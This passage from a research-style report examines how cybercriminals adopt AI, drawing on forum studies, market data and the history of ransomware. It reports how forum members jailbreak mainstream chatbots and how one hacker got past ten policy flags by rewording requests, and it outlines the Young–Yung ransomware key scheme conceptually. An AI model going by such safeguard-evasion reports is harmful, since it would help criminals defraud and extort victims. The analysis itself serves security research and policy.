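A developer can also try to keep a dangerous skill out of a model by removing the relevant material before training, one of the few safeguards that remain in place after the model is downloaded. A model trained to refuse still contains the knowledge, and further training can bring it out. If the material was never there, a user who wants the skill has to find suitable examples and train the model on them. Rescorla notes that this additional training is fairly cheap compared with building a model from scratch, but it requires data and expertise that a casual criminal may lack.

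Before publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed cyberattack material, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33%, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement. Anyone who switched from K3 to K3.1 Pro still got a much better hacking tool.

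If these scores are treated as the chance that one attempt succeeds, the removal raised the cost per success by 12%. That cost was still about 59% lower than with Kimi K3, assuming an attempt costs the same with either model. Because the 12% figure is based on average scores, it would understate the removal's effect if the tasks the model could no longer do were the ones that matter most in a serious attack.

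There are at least two likely reasons so much of the skill survived. Many of a model's abilities come from general training rather than from lessons in a particular subject, as Rescorla explains, and a model that gets better at programming will tend to get better at hacking. The removal may also have come late. K3.1 Pro uses the same base model as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in the later stages of training (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), so it probably kept what the base had already learned. Removal should work better for subjects that developers can separate more cleanly from what their paying customers want.

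### The adaptation buffer

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the period before a dangerous capability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". It opens when people can clearly foresee what attackers will soon be able to do with AI, and society can use it to prepare. Toner argues that few organisations can build the most advanced models, because these keep getting more expensive to train, but that the cost of reproducing any given capability falls quickly. A permanent ban on, say, models that can help a novice attack a power grid would therefore have to cover more and more people and machines. Toner instead favours delaying the spread of such models and using the time to prepare.

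The length of the buffer depends on the attacker. AISI's lag implies a buffer of four to seven months for someone who needs an open model that can hack as well as today's best models. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026, so an open model of similar hacking ability could arrive between mid-March and mid-June 2027, or sooner if the lag is counted from GPT-6 Astra. Someone who needs the model to run on a personal computer may have to wait longer. Puri found that the model size needed for a given benchmark score fell about tenfold in a year. At that rate, the abilities of a model as large as Kimi K3 would fit into 30 billion parameters after about two years, though the rate comes from older and much weaker models. Someone who can get past a hosted model's safeguards faces no buffer after the launch.

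Surprise also shortens the buffer, because people can't start preparing until they know what to prepare for. AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy range, and two models solved it on their first attempt. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer", Constantin reports. Toner also worries about new techniques that suddenly make models already in circulation more capable. Uren reports something similar on a small scale, as researchers get better at using open models that are behind the best ones to find software flaws.

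Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases for some months, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting capabilities earlier. Based on trials of how much models help people make biological weapons, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens.

For hacking, Toner suggests using that time to train the operators of critical infrastructure, build the best models into widely used defensive software, and plan for recovery from a major attack. For biology, the suggestions include screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring for outbreaks, stockpiling protective equipment, and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. Toner offers these as a sketch rather than expert advice, and doubts that they would be enough if several new threats arrived within a few years.

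Four to seven months is enough time for a software company to fix a known flaw, but hardly enough for a country to build new vaccine capacity. It is also short compared with the time businesses take to adopt new tools. At the pace the Census surveys recorded up to October 2026, seven months would add fewer than five percentage points to the share of American businesses using AI. A plan that requires each hospital or power company to adopt its own AI defences would therefore reach few of them in time. Toner's idea of building the defences into software these organisations already use avoids much of this delay, provided they install the updates.

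## Skill: what criminals on forums gained from AI

A fraudster who has a chatbot account, or runs an open model on a rented machine, still has to get something useful out of the AI. AI might replace skill, so that a beginner can do what used to take an expert, or it might multiply skill, so that competent people get more done. Suppose an attack takes 40 points of skill, and a forum has 100 members with 50 points and 10,000 members with 2. If AI doubles everyone's skill, the 100 skilled members work faster, but the beginners have only 4 points and still can't carry out the attack. The number of possible attackers rises from 100 to 10,100 if AI instead lifts everyone to at least 40 points.

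Much of the evidence on which of these is happening comes from criminals' own conversations, which are hard to interpret. Hughes and colleagues searched CrimeBB, a University of Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. Their search terms included "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding", which means having AI write a program from plain-language instructions while paying little attention to the code. They found 97,895 threads that began between November 2022 and 10 December 2025. Not all of these threads are about AI, because the search terms also included ordinary words such as "model" and "prompt".

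Two researchers then analysed about 3,200 threads. They drew 300 at random across forums and dates, and another 300 from topics their software had identified. An AI model picked the remaining 2,603 because they seemed to be about vibe coding or hacking with AI. Those threads were longer and more relevant, but on their own they gave a "wholly misleading" picture, since forum members mostly used AI for other things. One researcher also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

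*What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) draws on much less material but includes more exclusive forums. The researchers' partner, the security company Flare Systems, collects posts from forums that admit only invited or vetted members. A search for malicious uses of AI between January and July 2025 returned 12,707 threads, of which the researchers kept 163, with messages from 1,661 people on 21 forums. About 45% of these threads came from XSS and Exploit.in, two of the vetted forums. The researchers rated 32% of the conversations as technically expert and 40% as no more advanced than everyday chatbot use. They left out threads about pornographic images, crypto investing and long lists of free tools, so their figures don't measure how common each use of AI is among criminals.

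### Purpose-built criminal chatbots

In the months after ChatGPT appeared, sellers began advertising chatbots made for crime, such as WormGPT and FraudGPT. The adverts promised beginners that these tools could replace criminal skill, so if AI could do that, the effect should have shown first with these chatbots.

In the threads that Hughes and colleagues read, people mostly asked for free access to these chatbots or speculated about the future of hacking. Users who had tried the chatbots complained that they didn't produce working code without expert guidance. The researchers found no significant evidence of beginners using one successfully, either to learn or to build a working tool. The apparent developers of one well-known product took it off the market. They admitted that it ran on GPT-J 6B, a small open model, and that users could get equal or better answers by jailbreaking ChatGPT,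 which means wording requests to get around its safeguards. Discussion of such products declined from early 2024.

Members of the vetted forums were no more impressed a year later. Dupont and colleagues counted 27 criminal AI products in 50 threads, but 21 came up only once or twice. Members dismissed several as scams or renamed jailbroken versions of ChatGPT. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) reports 32 listings for uncensored models on three forums. Twenty promoted applications such as WormGPT, again supposedly running on GPT-J 6B. In the other 12, skilled users explained how to set up a similar model at home, so buyers could have had one for free.

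Security companies describe a more active market. Muncaster (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*, reports that Cynthia Kaiser of Halcyon sees a surge in AI crime tools for sale. Underhill (2026), in *DIG AI*, describes an uncensored chatbot that appeared on the dark web in 2025. Sophos' *AI in the underground* shows a wide range of tools that sellers market as AI-enabled, though Sophos did not test whether they work.

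Both accounts can be right. The number of products on sale reflects what sellers think people will pay for, and a seller can add "AI" to an old product at no cost. Users' reviews are better evidence of whether the products help, and most are negative. Mainstream models are also a better alternative for criminals. ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* describes most of them as trying to use existing models maliciously, because that is cheaper, faster and more reliable than building their own. In October 2026, Sandle's *AI-as-a-service* reported much the same, with criminals trading prompts, tools and access.

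### Jailbreaks that last a week

Anyone who prefers a mainstream model has to deal with its safeguards. Hughes and colleagues found that forum members had some early success with jailbreaks but became frustrated from late 2024, when working jailbreaks were hard to find and usually lasted a few days or a week. Some members moved to open models, where a jailbreak keeps working because nobody updates the model, but found them slower and much less capable. By 2026, the jailbreaks that members shared had become elaborate.

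Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards hinder beginners and make AI-assisted crime harder to run at scale, even though determined people get past them. They call this result possibly counter-intuitive, since their paper is otherwise critical of the AI industry. Discussions on the vetted forums give it some support. Jailbreaking made up 12.8% of the passages that Dupont and colleagues coded, compared with 8.8% for how to use legal AI products for crime once they were accessible. Members considered DeepSeek easy to jailbreak and Claude hard. When some suggested running a model at home, another replied that a gaming computer would never provide even 1% of a commercial model's power.

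Complaints on forums can't show how many people safeguards stop, because forums attract people who are stuck. The hacker whose files OALABS obtained got past ten policy flags by rewording the requests, and someone who can do that has no reason to ask strangers for a jailbreak.

Forum members also worried that using AI would expose them. Experienced users on the vetted forums assumed that OpenAI and Anthropic cooperate with the police, and advised others to remove every identifying detail from a prompt, including folder names. They suspected that criminal chatbots were police traps, or had back doors through which the seller could take whatever the buyer had stolen. Criminals risk prison if their prompts are exposed, whereas a company that pastes customer data into a chatbot risks a fine or a lawsuit. These fears seem unlikely to stop many people from using AI altogether, but they probably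 do discourage them from giving a hosted model the details of an actual crime, which the model would often need in order to help.

### Beginners and experienced coders

Hughes and colleagues found that almost all the benefit of AI for programming went to people who could already code. These users broke an ordinary task into small steps, had a chatbot write each one, and corrected the mistakes. They used AI instead of searching for error messages and copying from reference sheets, but lost some of the time they saved to checking its work. Up to the end of 2025, the researchers saw no credible account of a forum member using AI to discover a new software flaw or meaningfully improve malware.

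Beginners had less use for AI, partly because they could already run the ready-made scripts that circulate on forums. A beginner who instead asks AI for a new program gets untested code and, if it fails, can't tell which part is broken or what to ask for next. L in the adoption inequality is large for beginners because learning to use AI well includes learning to program. Many newcomers also joined forums to learn from other hackers and be accepted by them, which a chatbot doesn't offer.

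Opinion on the vetted forums was similar. In April 2025, one programmer on the forums studied by Dupont and colleagues wrote that AI had made it a little easier to produce scripts and phishing emails, but that good malware still required advanced knowledge. The programmer added that the people behind the AI-written malware that did work "actually knew their craft".

Experts have a motive to talk like this. Technical skill brings them status on hacking forums and, for some, income, and a tool that made it worthless would threaten both. The programmer just quoted admitted they might be trying to protect a job. *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too* (Palmer, 2026) reports that Sophos found the same anxiety in 2026. Some people who write malware by hand expected sellers of AI tools to take their customers, and one warned that the products would also get worse.

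So the experts' claim that AI only helps experts is somewhat suspect. The beginners' own posts are harder to dismiss, because newcomers gain no status by admitting failure. Hughes and colleagues found many complaints from newcomers in the first half of 2026, after the tools had improved a great deal, and these suggested that substantial expertise was still needed.

### Is it the same in lawful work?

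Lawful programmers show a similar split. *Who is using AI to code?*, a 2026 study of GitHub by Simone Daniotti and colleagues, found that less experienced programmers used AI more, but that the gains in output went to experienced ones. But Hughes and colleagues cite an experiment from early 2025 in which AI made experienced open-source developers 19% slower, although they had expected it to make them faster. Coding tools have since changed so much that this result is now mainly a reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI helps them, including those on criminal forums.

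Customer support shows the opposite pattern. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 support agents at a company that introduced software to suggest replies. Agents with the software solved about 15% more problems per hour on average. The least experienced and least skilled agents gained the most, while the best ones gained little. The software was trained on past conversations, including those of the best agents, and beginners picked up some of their know-how from its suggestions.

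A likely reason for the difference is how easily a beginner can judge the output. A new support agent can tell whether a suggested reply makes sense, and one clumsy sentence does little damage, whereas a new programmer can't judge 500 lines of code by reading them, and one wrong line may stop the whole program. If that is right, AI should replace skill in deceiving people before skill in writing malware, because a scam conversation is much closer to customer support than to programming.

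Hughes and colleagues saw running bots and writing approach messages and social frauds as the most disruptive uses. Dupont and colleagues found that forum members had more success adapting AI to scams than to malware. Some members were designing assistants for fraudulent call centres that would suggest arguments to the human caller in real time. These assistants are nearly the same product that Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied.

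### When forum users took up AI coding

Hughes and colleagues later extended their data to 10 July 2026, for a total of 175,290 threads, and read 575 of them closely. The main change was that from January 2026 forum members began using Claude in large numbers for vibe coding, much as people in legitimate industry do. They mostly wanted the ordinary code that any online business needs, and few used it for specifically criminal programs.

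This is the most direct comparison available between the two adoption lags, and it shows no visible gap. Forum members have no procurement department, legal review or auditors. If these had held software companies back, forum members should have adopted AI well before them. A simpler explanation is that the tools became good enough around the turn of the year, which raised G above the costs for both groups at about the same time. But businesses adopt AI most readily for programming, so the comparison doesn't extend to hospitals or power companies, where approval may well take longer than waiting for a better model.

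The finding has weaknesses. An AI classifier picked out 548 of the 575 threads, and the researchers had already found that this method over-represents vibe coding. A separate count of product names supports the finding, because the number of threads mentioning Claude rose rapidly in early 2026. But the researchers didn't measure what share of forum members adopted it or when industry did, so "about the same time" could easily mean a few months apart. The two groups also overlap. In the earlier data, the members who were happy with AI coding were mostly describing their day jobs or hobbies, and someone who has learned to use Claude at work doesn't have to learn it again to build a fraudulent website.

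Opinion had changed slowly before that. In November 2023, Sophos found a lot of scepticism and only limited innovation on several forums. A year later, its *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train (yet)* reported only a slight shift, with many members still sceptical. In March 2025, the administrators of Exploit.in opened an AI section after members asked for it, and one of them complained that the forum was falling behind.

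Dupont and colleagues interpret this period using the sociologist Everett Rogers's diffusion theory. In that theory, people hear about an innovation, form an opinion of it, decide whether to adopt it, start using it, and then keep it or drop it. They adopt sooner if it has a clear advantage, suits what they already do, and is simple, easy to try and visibly successful for others. AI is very easy to try, but criminals can't easily see whether it works for others, because those who profit from a method have good reason to keep quiet and those who boast about one may be selling it.

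Rogers calls the first 2.5% of adopters innovators. Dupont and colleagues judged that malicious AI had reached about that stage by July 2025, with a small core of experts still debating which tools to use and what for. This is an impression from the volume and tone of discussion, since nobody had counted adopters. If it was roughly right, and use then spread by imitation at the rate seen in American businesses (b = 0.5 a year), only about 4% would have adopted by July 2026. Reaching even 20% by then would have required a b of about 2.3. Mass adoption in early 2026 therefore looks more like a tool improving enough to meet many people's thresholds at once than like members copying one another. But the two studies may cover different uses of AI, and its use for specifically criminal tasks may still have been at an early stage when its use for ordinary code took off.

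Dupont and colleagues also propose adding "change retardants" to the theory, meaning factors that slow an innovation's spread among criminals in particular. Their examples include contradictory information, fear of arrest or betrayal, and well-publicised failures. They suggest that police could add to these by flooding markets with fake AI products or planting stories about criminals who were exposed by their use of AI. Businesses face no equivalent, since nobody is trying to sabotage the information they rely on. These tactics are untested, and would probably work better against little-known criminal chatbots than against Claude or ChatGPT, which forum members can try for themselves.

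Taking up AI didn't make most forum members rich, because a tool gives no one an advantage once everybody has it. From January 2026, Hughes and colleagues often saw people announce a finished AI-assisted project and then complain that they couldn't make money from it. Prices for programming work fell, and some members did low-paid manual jobs alongside their frauds.

### Plenty of talk among hackers, almost none among launderers

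Sundriyal and colleagues sorted their nine Dread communities into six stages of a fraud, from making the tools to laundering the money. They then searched for 32 AI-related terms and found them in 1,102 posts and comments.

| Stage | Communities | Posts and comments with AI terms | Share of the stage's content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making tools | Hacking | 682 | 1.04% |
| Getting stolen data | Carding, skimmers | 96 | 0.09% |
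| Sharing techniques | Fraud, refunds | 286 | 0.17% |
| Forging identities | Fake ID, forgeries | 30 | 0.18% |
| Defrauding banks | Banks | 3 | 0.05% |
| Laundering | Laundromat | 5 | 0.04% |

The hacking community produced 62% of all the mentions. Sundriyal and colleagues describe AI as saturating the communities that build knowledge, but "saturating" overstates a 1% share of the content. The true share must be higher, because the list of terms left out "AI" on its own. In the hacking community, posts about AI drew no more comments than other posts, which is better evidence that AI had become ordinary there. In the communities that trade stolen card data, where the subject was still unusual, posts about AI drew a median of eight comments, compared with four for other posts, though only 29 posts were about AI.

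The lags of 18 and 27 months before the first mention of AI in the bank fraud and laundering communities are based on only three and five mentions, respectively. When mentions are this rare, the first is likely to come late even if nothing delays it. If three mentions fell at random between ChatGPT's release and January 2026, the first would come after 18 months or more at least one time in ten, so the bank fraud lag could easily be chance. With five mentions, a wait of 27 months or more would happen less than one time in a hundred. But all five laundering mentions were comments, and if several came from one conversation, there were fewer independent events and the lag is less surprising. The evidence that these communities rarely discussed AI is much stronger than the evidence for when they started.

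Ignorance of AI can't be the whole explanation, because more than a quarter of the people who posted in the bank fraud community (539 of 2,065) and the laundering community (985 of 3,478) also posted at some point in the hacking community, where members discussed AI most. Some may have left before ChatGPT appeared. A better guess is that AI offered them little. Someone laundering money needs bank accounts, accomplices and a way to turn cryptocurrency into cash, and a chatbot supplies none of these.

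The criminals may instead have used AI without mentioning it. Sundriyal and colleagues say they can't tell whether the cause is a real limit, a lag that hasn't ended or discretion. Among the later stages, they expect AI to become useful in practice for laundering first, because people who post about it discuss their problems at length. Laundering posts draw a median of four comments, more than posts about any other stage.

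### Would successful users talk?

All three studies may miss criminals who use AI without posting about it. Palmer reports that Sophos suspects some are quietly testing it while louder forum members argue about it. Hughes and colleagues reply that when a method works, somebody on these forums usually soon sells it, writes a guide to it or offers to run it for others. They found hardly any of this for AI in hacking.

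The reply is reasonable, but it is weaker for AI than for older tools. Hughes and colleagues describe members asking for simple AI bots and being told to use the mainstream companies' agents, which could already do much of the job. If the best tool is a subscription that anyone can buy, criminals may never need their own market for it. A fall in discussion can also mean different things. Threads about using AI to write web articles peaked early and then declined, which the researchers take as a sign that the method worked and people stopped needing advice. Talk of criminal chatbots also declined, but they infer that those products were useless. The content of the posts supports both interpretations, which could not be drawn from the number of posts alone.

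The people who post on these forums may also not be representative of criminals. CrimeBB covers forums that anyone can join, so it misses closed groups, and some criminals may have moved to Telegram or Discord. Dupont and colleagues partly fill this gap by studying vetted forums, and it is reassuring that they found much the same scepticism there. But some posters on both kinds of forum are undercover police or security analysts, who have to join in regularly to keep their cover.

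The studies are also old by the standards of AI. The Dread data end in January 2026, those from the vetted forums in July 2025, and those from CrimeBB in July 2026. None covers the rise in AI-assisted attacks that Britain's NCSC has reported since September. In October, IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026) described a hacker who had reportedly used AI agents to break into more than 100 company websites. The number of victims alone can't show whether AI amplified an expert's skill or did all the skilled work for a beginner.

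## Organisation, trust and getting paid

Most criminals have far fewer systems to connect AI to than a company does, and a gang of five can switch tools in an afternoon. But a stolen card number or a hacked network earns nothing until someone turns it into money, and that often takes several people, who can't safely advertise for partners or sue each other. For criminals, integration mostly means making a tool work with these partners and with a way of getting paid.

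### How a new crime grows

*A “sophisticated attack”?* (Collier and Clayton, 2022) describes a fraud that can illustrate the entrepreneurship framework of Anderson and colleagues, from preconditions to saturation. In April 2020, a 17-year-old schoolboy in England copied the website of Love2shop, which sells gift vouchers, and bought Google adverts so that the copy appeared above the real site. He took it down a week later, having made £6,000. Police then found that he owned 197 PayPal accounts, which had received £323,000 in total.

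The fraud relied on online shopping, search adverts and payment accounts, which legitimate companies had already built. It was easy to start, because copying a website is easy, and the adverts let it grow. AI could have copied the website faster, but the likely bottleneck was receiving the money. One account that takes in hundreds of thousands of pounds attracts attention, so criminals commonly open many. Defenders were slow to respond, and police began investigating only after customers complained. Saturation would have come later, perhaps when rival fraudsters bid up the price of the adverts.

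Many attackers don't need better technology because defences are so weak. Collier and Clayton cite a 2011 British government estimate that at least 80% of successful attacks exploited weaknesses that simple good practice would have avoided. In 2022 they judged that cybercrime had largely stabilised, at around half of all crime committed for gain. The main recent change was that ransomware gangs, which lock a victim's files and demand payment, had moved from individuals to companies. They had also begun stealing data, so that they could still threaten victims who had backups. The gangs had changed their business model rather than their technique, which is probably the closest criminal equivalent to rebuilding a factory around the electric motor.

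Gangs' lack of outside capital makes such changes harder, but one reader of Light Blue Touchpaper commented that this matters less than it used to. A criminal whose rented servers are seized can get a new credit card and rebuild everything from saved scripts. AI subscriptions are also cheap to start and replace, so a lack of outside capital should delay gangs much less in using existing models than in building new ones.

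### Buying a crime in parts

In crime-as-a-service, specialists sell or rent criminal tools and services to other criminals. Collier, Clayton and colleagues, in *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, contrast it with the older trade in hacking tools, which buyers still had to learn to use. For example, a provider may run a botnet, a network of infected computers, and rent it out. The customer needs no technical skill to choose a website, which the botnet then floods with traffic until it goes offline.

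The provider pays the costs of learning and integration (L and I in the adoption inequality) and spreads them over all its customers. If an AI service costs $20,000 to build and 400 people rent it, each has to cover only $50. A count of criminals who have learned to use AI would therefore miss many who benefit from it.

But specialists don't sell everything. In *Plug and Prey?* (2018), van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues studied eight anonymous online markets between 2011 and 2017, from the original Silk Road to AlphaBay. They broke eight criminal business models, including extortion and card fraud, into 13 components that a criminal might want to buy. They used software to sort 44,060 listings and estimated sales from buyers' feedback.

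| Component | Listings | Estimated revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Cash-out | 12,125 | $7,864,000 |
| Websites and related services | 664 | $286,000 |
| Email lists and spam | 550 | $97,000 |
| Phone services | 261 | $75,000 |
| Malware | 310 | $58,000 |
| Botnets | 125 | $47,000 |
| Exploits for software flaws | 115 | $18,000 |
| Remote-access programs | 105 | $16,000 |
| Malicious phone apps | 144 | $13,000 |
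| Hosting | 20 | $1,000 |
| Customer support | None found | – |
| Code that alters a bank's page in the victim's browser | None found | – |
| Malicious JavaScript | None found | – |

The cash-out category brought in 93% of the revenue, but it mostly contained stolen card details, along with bank and PayPal accounts and guides to making money. Buyers could use these to commit fraud, but they still had to get the money out themselves. Sellers who exchanged bitcoin for cash made up a smaller part of the category, so the 93% figure is weak evidence that anyone could pay to have stolen money laundered.

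The malware figure is tiny compared with the more than $1 billion the FBI attributed to ransomware in 2016 alone. If a newcomer could have assembled a ransomware business from parts sold in these markets, such profits should have caused a rush to buy them. Van Wegberg and colleagues saw growth but no such rush, and concluded that some critical parts remained hard to outsource.

Criminals may also have bought the parts elsewhere. The researchers acknowledge that anonymous markets are poorly suited to subscriptions, profit-sharing schemes and services in languages other than English. Their estimates are lower bounds, and their data end in 2017. Some developers were already selling ransomware as a service by then, so the markets of 2017 are weak evidence about what a newcomer can buy today.

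The researchers explain the pattern using transaction cost economics, a theory of when a business should make something rather than buy it. Standard goods suit anonymous markets because the buyer can easily switch to another seller. A component made for one crime is hard to buy or sell elsewhere, so the buyer needs either a trusted partner or the skill to make it. AI can help criminals make such components, which may matter more to them than cheaper versions of what they could already buy.

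### Trading with people you can't sue

A criminal who orders a service from a stranger may receive nothing, or may be dealing with the police. Lusthaus's *The Cybercrime Industry* draws on almost 250 interviews in 20 countries with police, security professionals and former cybercriminals to explain how a large industry grew despite these risks. In the 1990s, criminals traded in chat channels that kept no record of past conversations, so honest sellers struggled to build a reputation. The forums that replaced them around 2000 kept old posts and customers' reviews.

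Forums also developed substitutes for courts. Closed forums commonly require two members to vouch for each newcomer, and may make those members repay anyone the newcomer cheats. Arbitrators read chat logs, decide who broke an agreement and usually expel the guilty party. Escrow agents hold the buyer's money until the goods arrive, often for a fee of 3% to 5%.

Escrow can make fraud by partners a fairly small cost. Suppose a service has price p and a share q of sellers disappear with the money. A buyer who keeps trying until one delivers pays p/(1 − q) on average. With an honest escrow agent who charges a fee f, the same service costs p(1 + f). At a fee of 5%, escrow is cheaper if more than about 4.8% of sellers are frauds. But escrow works best for goods that a buyer can check on delivery, such as a database of card numbers, and does much less for a partnership that lasts for months.

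Even elite forums don't enforce their rules consistently. Darkode, a vetted forum that ran from 2008 to 2015, had no formal escrow system, and its administrators imposed clear penalties in only a minority of disputes. One former cybercriminal told Lusthaus, "you're in the business of stealing money, you're going to get ripped off". But legitimate courts and online marketplaces also leave many disputes unresolved. A former spammer said that companies with signed contracts had cheated him more often than criminals had.

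Police infiltration can do more damage than an individual fraud. In the mid-2000s, the FBI agent Keith Mularski joined DarkMarket, a leading English-language forum, under a false name and became one of its administrators. Arrests followed, and many experienced criminals left the large forums for small groups of people they knew. They were safer there but had fewer potential partners and fewer places to hear about a new method. If adoption spreads by imitation, this move lowers b, the strength of imitation.

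Reputation also affects who can introduce a new product. *Go See a Specialist?* (van Wegberg, Miedema and colleagues, 2020) suggests that criminals who outsource care more about who the seller is than about differences between products. An unknown seller with an excellent AI tool may therefore attract few buyers, while an established one could distribute it quickly. Fewer than 10% of the sellers in the 2018 study earned 80% of the revenue from criminal components, so adoption by a few sellers could matter a great deal.

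### Which side has it harder?

Malicious and commercial users can buy the same AI, but they differ in what else they need to put it to use. The last column of this table is a judgement, because nobody has measured these delays side by side.

| What the user needs | Legitimate business | Criminal group | Who is delayed more |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fit with existing systems | Old software and scattered data | Few old systems, but outside partners | Business |
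| Compliance and liability | Lawyers, regulators and insurers | No compliance, but a risk of arrest | Business |
| Quality assurance | Tests, reviews and certification | The crime has to work often enough to pay | Business |
| Staff consent | Training and negotiation | Few staff, though any of them may inform | Business |
| Capital | Loans and investors | Past profits | Criminals |
| Enforceable agreements | Contracts and courts | Reputation, arbitration and escrow | Criminals |
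| Skilled people | Open hiring | Referrals and vouching | Criminals |
| Customers | Open advertising | Adverts that police can also read | Criminals |
| Payment | Banks and card companies | Cryptocurrency or other people's accounts | Criminals |

Most of the delays criminals face come from dealing with other people, so someone who uses AI alone, for a crime they already commit, avoids most of them. This fits the finding that forum members took up AI coding at about the same time as industry, since writing code requires no new partner. A criminal starting a new kind of business faces nearly all of these delays at once.

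### From the AIDS Trojan to CryptoLocker

Ransomware is a good test case because a workable technique existed for many years before criminals used it widely. The first well-known example was the AIDS Trojan of 1989. Its creator, Joseph Popp, posted about 20,000 floppy disks around the world. According to TechTarget's *The history and evolution of ransomware attacks*, the program on the disks blocked access to the victim's files and demanded $189, to be sent to a post office box in Panama. It used the same key to lock and unlock the files, and specialists soon recovered it.

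Popp probably made little money. If 1% of recipients had paid, he would have received $37,800, or $1.89 per disk, which had to cover making each disk and posting it abroad. Open Forum's *Your money or your digital life* recounts that police also caught Popp, who faced 11 counts of blackmail but was unfit to stand trial.

In *Cryptovirology* (1996), the computer scientists Adam Young and Moti Yung solved the problem with the key. The attacker creates a public key that encrypts and a private key that decrypts, and puts only the public key in the malware. On each infected computer, the malware generates a random key, encrypts the files with it, encrypts that key with the public key, and erases the unencrypted copy of the random key. The victim sends the attacker the payment and the encrypted key, and the attacker decrypts the key and sends it back. Analysts who take the malware apart find only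 the public key, and a key that one victim has paid for won't decrypt another victim's files.

Young and Yung even proposed demanding electronic money. But between 2007 and 2010 the most successful extortion programs were "blockers", which Kaspersky's *The ransomware saga* distinguishes from malware that encrypts files. A blocker locks the screen, and an expert can often remove it without paying. The first file-encrypting ransomware to succeed on a large scale was CryptoLocker, which combined strong encryption with mass distribution by email and through a botnet. It appeared in September 2013, 24 years after the AIDS Trojan and 17 years after Young and Yung's paper.

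The usual explanation is that criminals lacked an anonymous way to get paid. Open Forum names two missing preconditions, which this report calls complements: communication that was hard to monitor and payment outside financial regulation. The anonymity network Tor provided the first in 2004, and cryptocurrencies later provided the second.

The dates only partly support this. Bitcoin launched in January 2009, more than four and a half years before CryptoLocker, so an anonymous currency wasn't enough by itself. It also wasn't strictly necessary for small ransoms. Many blockers collected money through premium-rate text messages, and victims could pay CryptoLocker's ransom, typically about $300, with prepaid vouchers as well as bitcoin. Cryptocurrency matters more for large demands. Hollywood Presbyterian Medical Center paid $17,000 in bitcoin, a sum that would have been awkward to send in vouchers.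 Cryptocurrency therefore explains the later attacks on hospitals and companies better than the first wave against individuals.

There are other explanations for the delay. *Cryptovirology*, Young and Yung's retrospective in Communications of the ACM, describes a time around 1995 when home computers were not always online and many people were only just getting an email address. Attackers had few cheap ways to reach victims, and most victims had less on their computers that they would pay to recover. Botnets and mass email later let attackers reach many people without the postage that Popp had to pay.

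Criminals may also have doubted that the method would work. Young and Yung recall that some people insisted no victim would ever pay, and that an expert reviewer considered their 2004 book of "little practical use" to people who studied malware seriously. Once some attacks succeeded, news coverage attracted more criminals, whose attacks led to more coverage. Such imitation would produce a long flat start followed by a steep rise. Blockers may also have delayed the switch to encryption, because criminals who were earning well from that simpler method had little to gain from changing.

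A single case can't separate these causes, because constant internet access, botnets, Tor and bitcoin all spread within about fifteen years. A way to collect payment was probably one of several things ransomware lacked, and the one that most affected how large a ransom could be. The long lag is also a poor guide to how quickly criminals will adopt AI. Popp had to invent a way to reach victims and collect from them, whereas a ransomware gang that adds AI today can already do both. A delay of many years is more plausible for a new crime that needs a new way of collecting money.

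### What AI can take over

Customer support is among the easiest work for AI to lighten. In ransomware, it means explaining to victims how to buy cryptocurrency, answering their questions and negotiating. It wasn't for sale on the markets of 2011 to 2017, so a gang had to do it itself or find someone it trusted. A chatbot can now do much of this in the victim's own language, so the gang doesn't need a translator either. According to Collier and Clayton, most people involved in cybercrime develop the skills of running a small business, such as marketing and managing customers. AI products already help legitimate firms with this work.

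Administration is another likely candidate for automation. The providers of rented botnets have to maintain servers and deal with complaints. In *Crime is boring*, Collier and colleagues describe this as tedious work that criminals outsource to poorly paid contractors. They argue that boredom can lead people to give up crime, so a service may depend on how long its administrators put up with the job. AI agents don't get bored, and software companies already use them to write and maintain code. If agents can keep a criminal service running with less human work, fewer services should close because their administrators got bored and quit.

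Replacing people with AI also reduces the trust a crime requires. Suppose a crime depends on five outside partners, each of whom independently delivers 90% of the time. All five will deliver 59% of the time. If AI replaces the translator and the person who handles victims, all three remaining partners will deliver 73% of the time. The criminal also has two fewer people who might talk to the police. Reducing the number of partners is probably AI's main effect on organisation, since it doesn't require criminals to trust one another more.

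Money laundering is much harder to automate, which fits how little the Dread laundering community discusses AI. AI may help a launderer forge documents and write to possible accomplices, but it can't supply willing accomplices or make a bank release the funds.

Laundering can therefore limit how much a gang gains from using AI in the rest of its work. If a gang steals $150,000 a month and can launder at most $200,000, using AI to double its thefts raises its usable income by only a third. To benefit fully, it would have to find more launderers, who could charge more if many gangs did this at once. Criminals whose victims pay in cryptocurrency avoid some of this work, but they still have to convert most of the money before they can spend it.

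AI may also weaken the institutions that let criminals trust strangers. Arbitrators rely on chat logs and screenshots, which AI makes easier to forge. Fraudulent sellers could use AI to write convincing reviews under many names, and police could use it to run more undercover accounts with the same number of officers. There is no good evidence yet of how much this happens. If it became common, criminals might again deal mostly with people they already know, and newcomers would find it harder to buy whatever AI couldn't make for them.

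## Fraud, spam and sexual images: uses that need little integration

A deceptive email, a cloned voice or a fake nude photograph is almost ready to use as soon as the model produces it. The user doesn't have to connect the AI to other systems and loses little from a bad result, so L, I and C in the adoption inequality are all small. If learning, integration and the fear of errors are what delay businesses, these misuses should have spread much faster than most commercial uses. Unlike someone who makes a sexual image of a colleague, a fraudster still has to collect and launder money.

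### Cloned voices and fake executives

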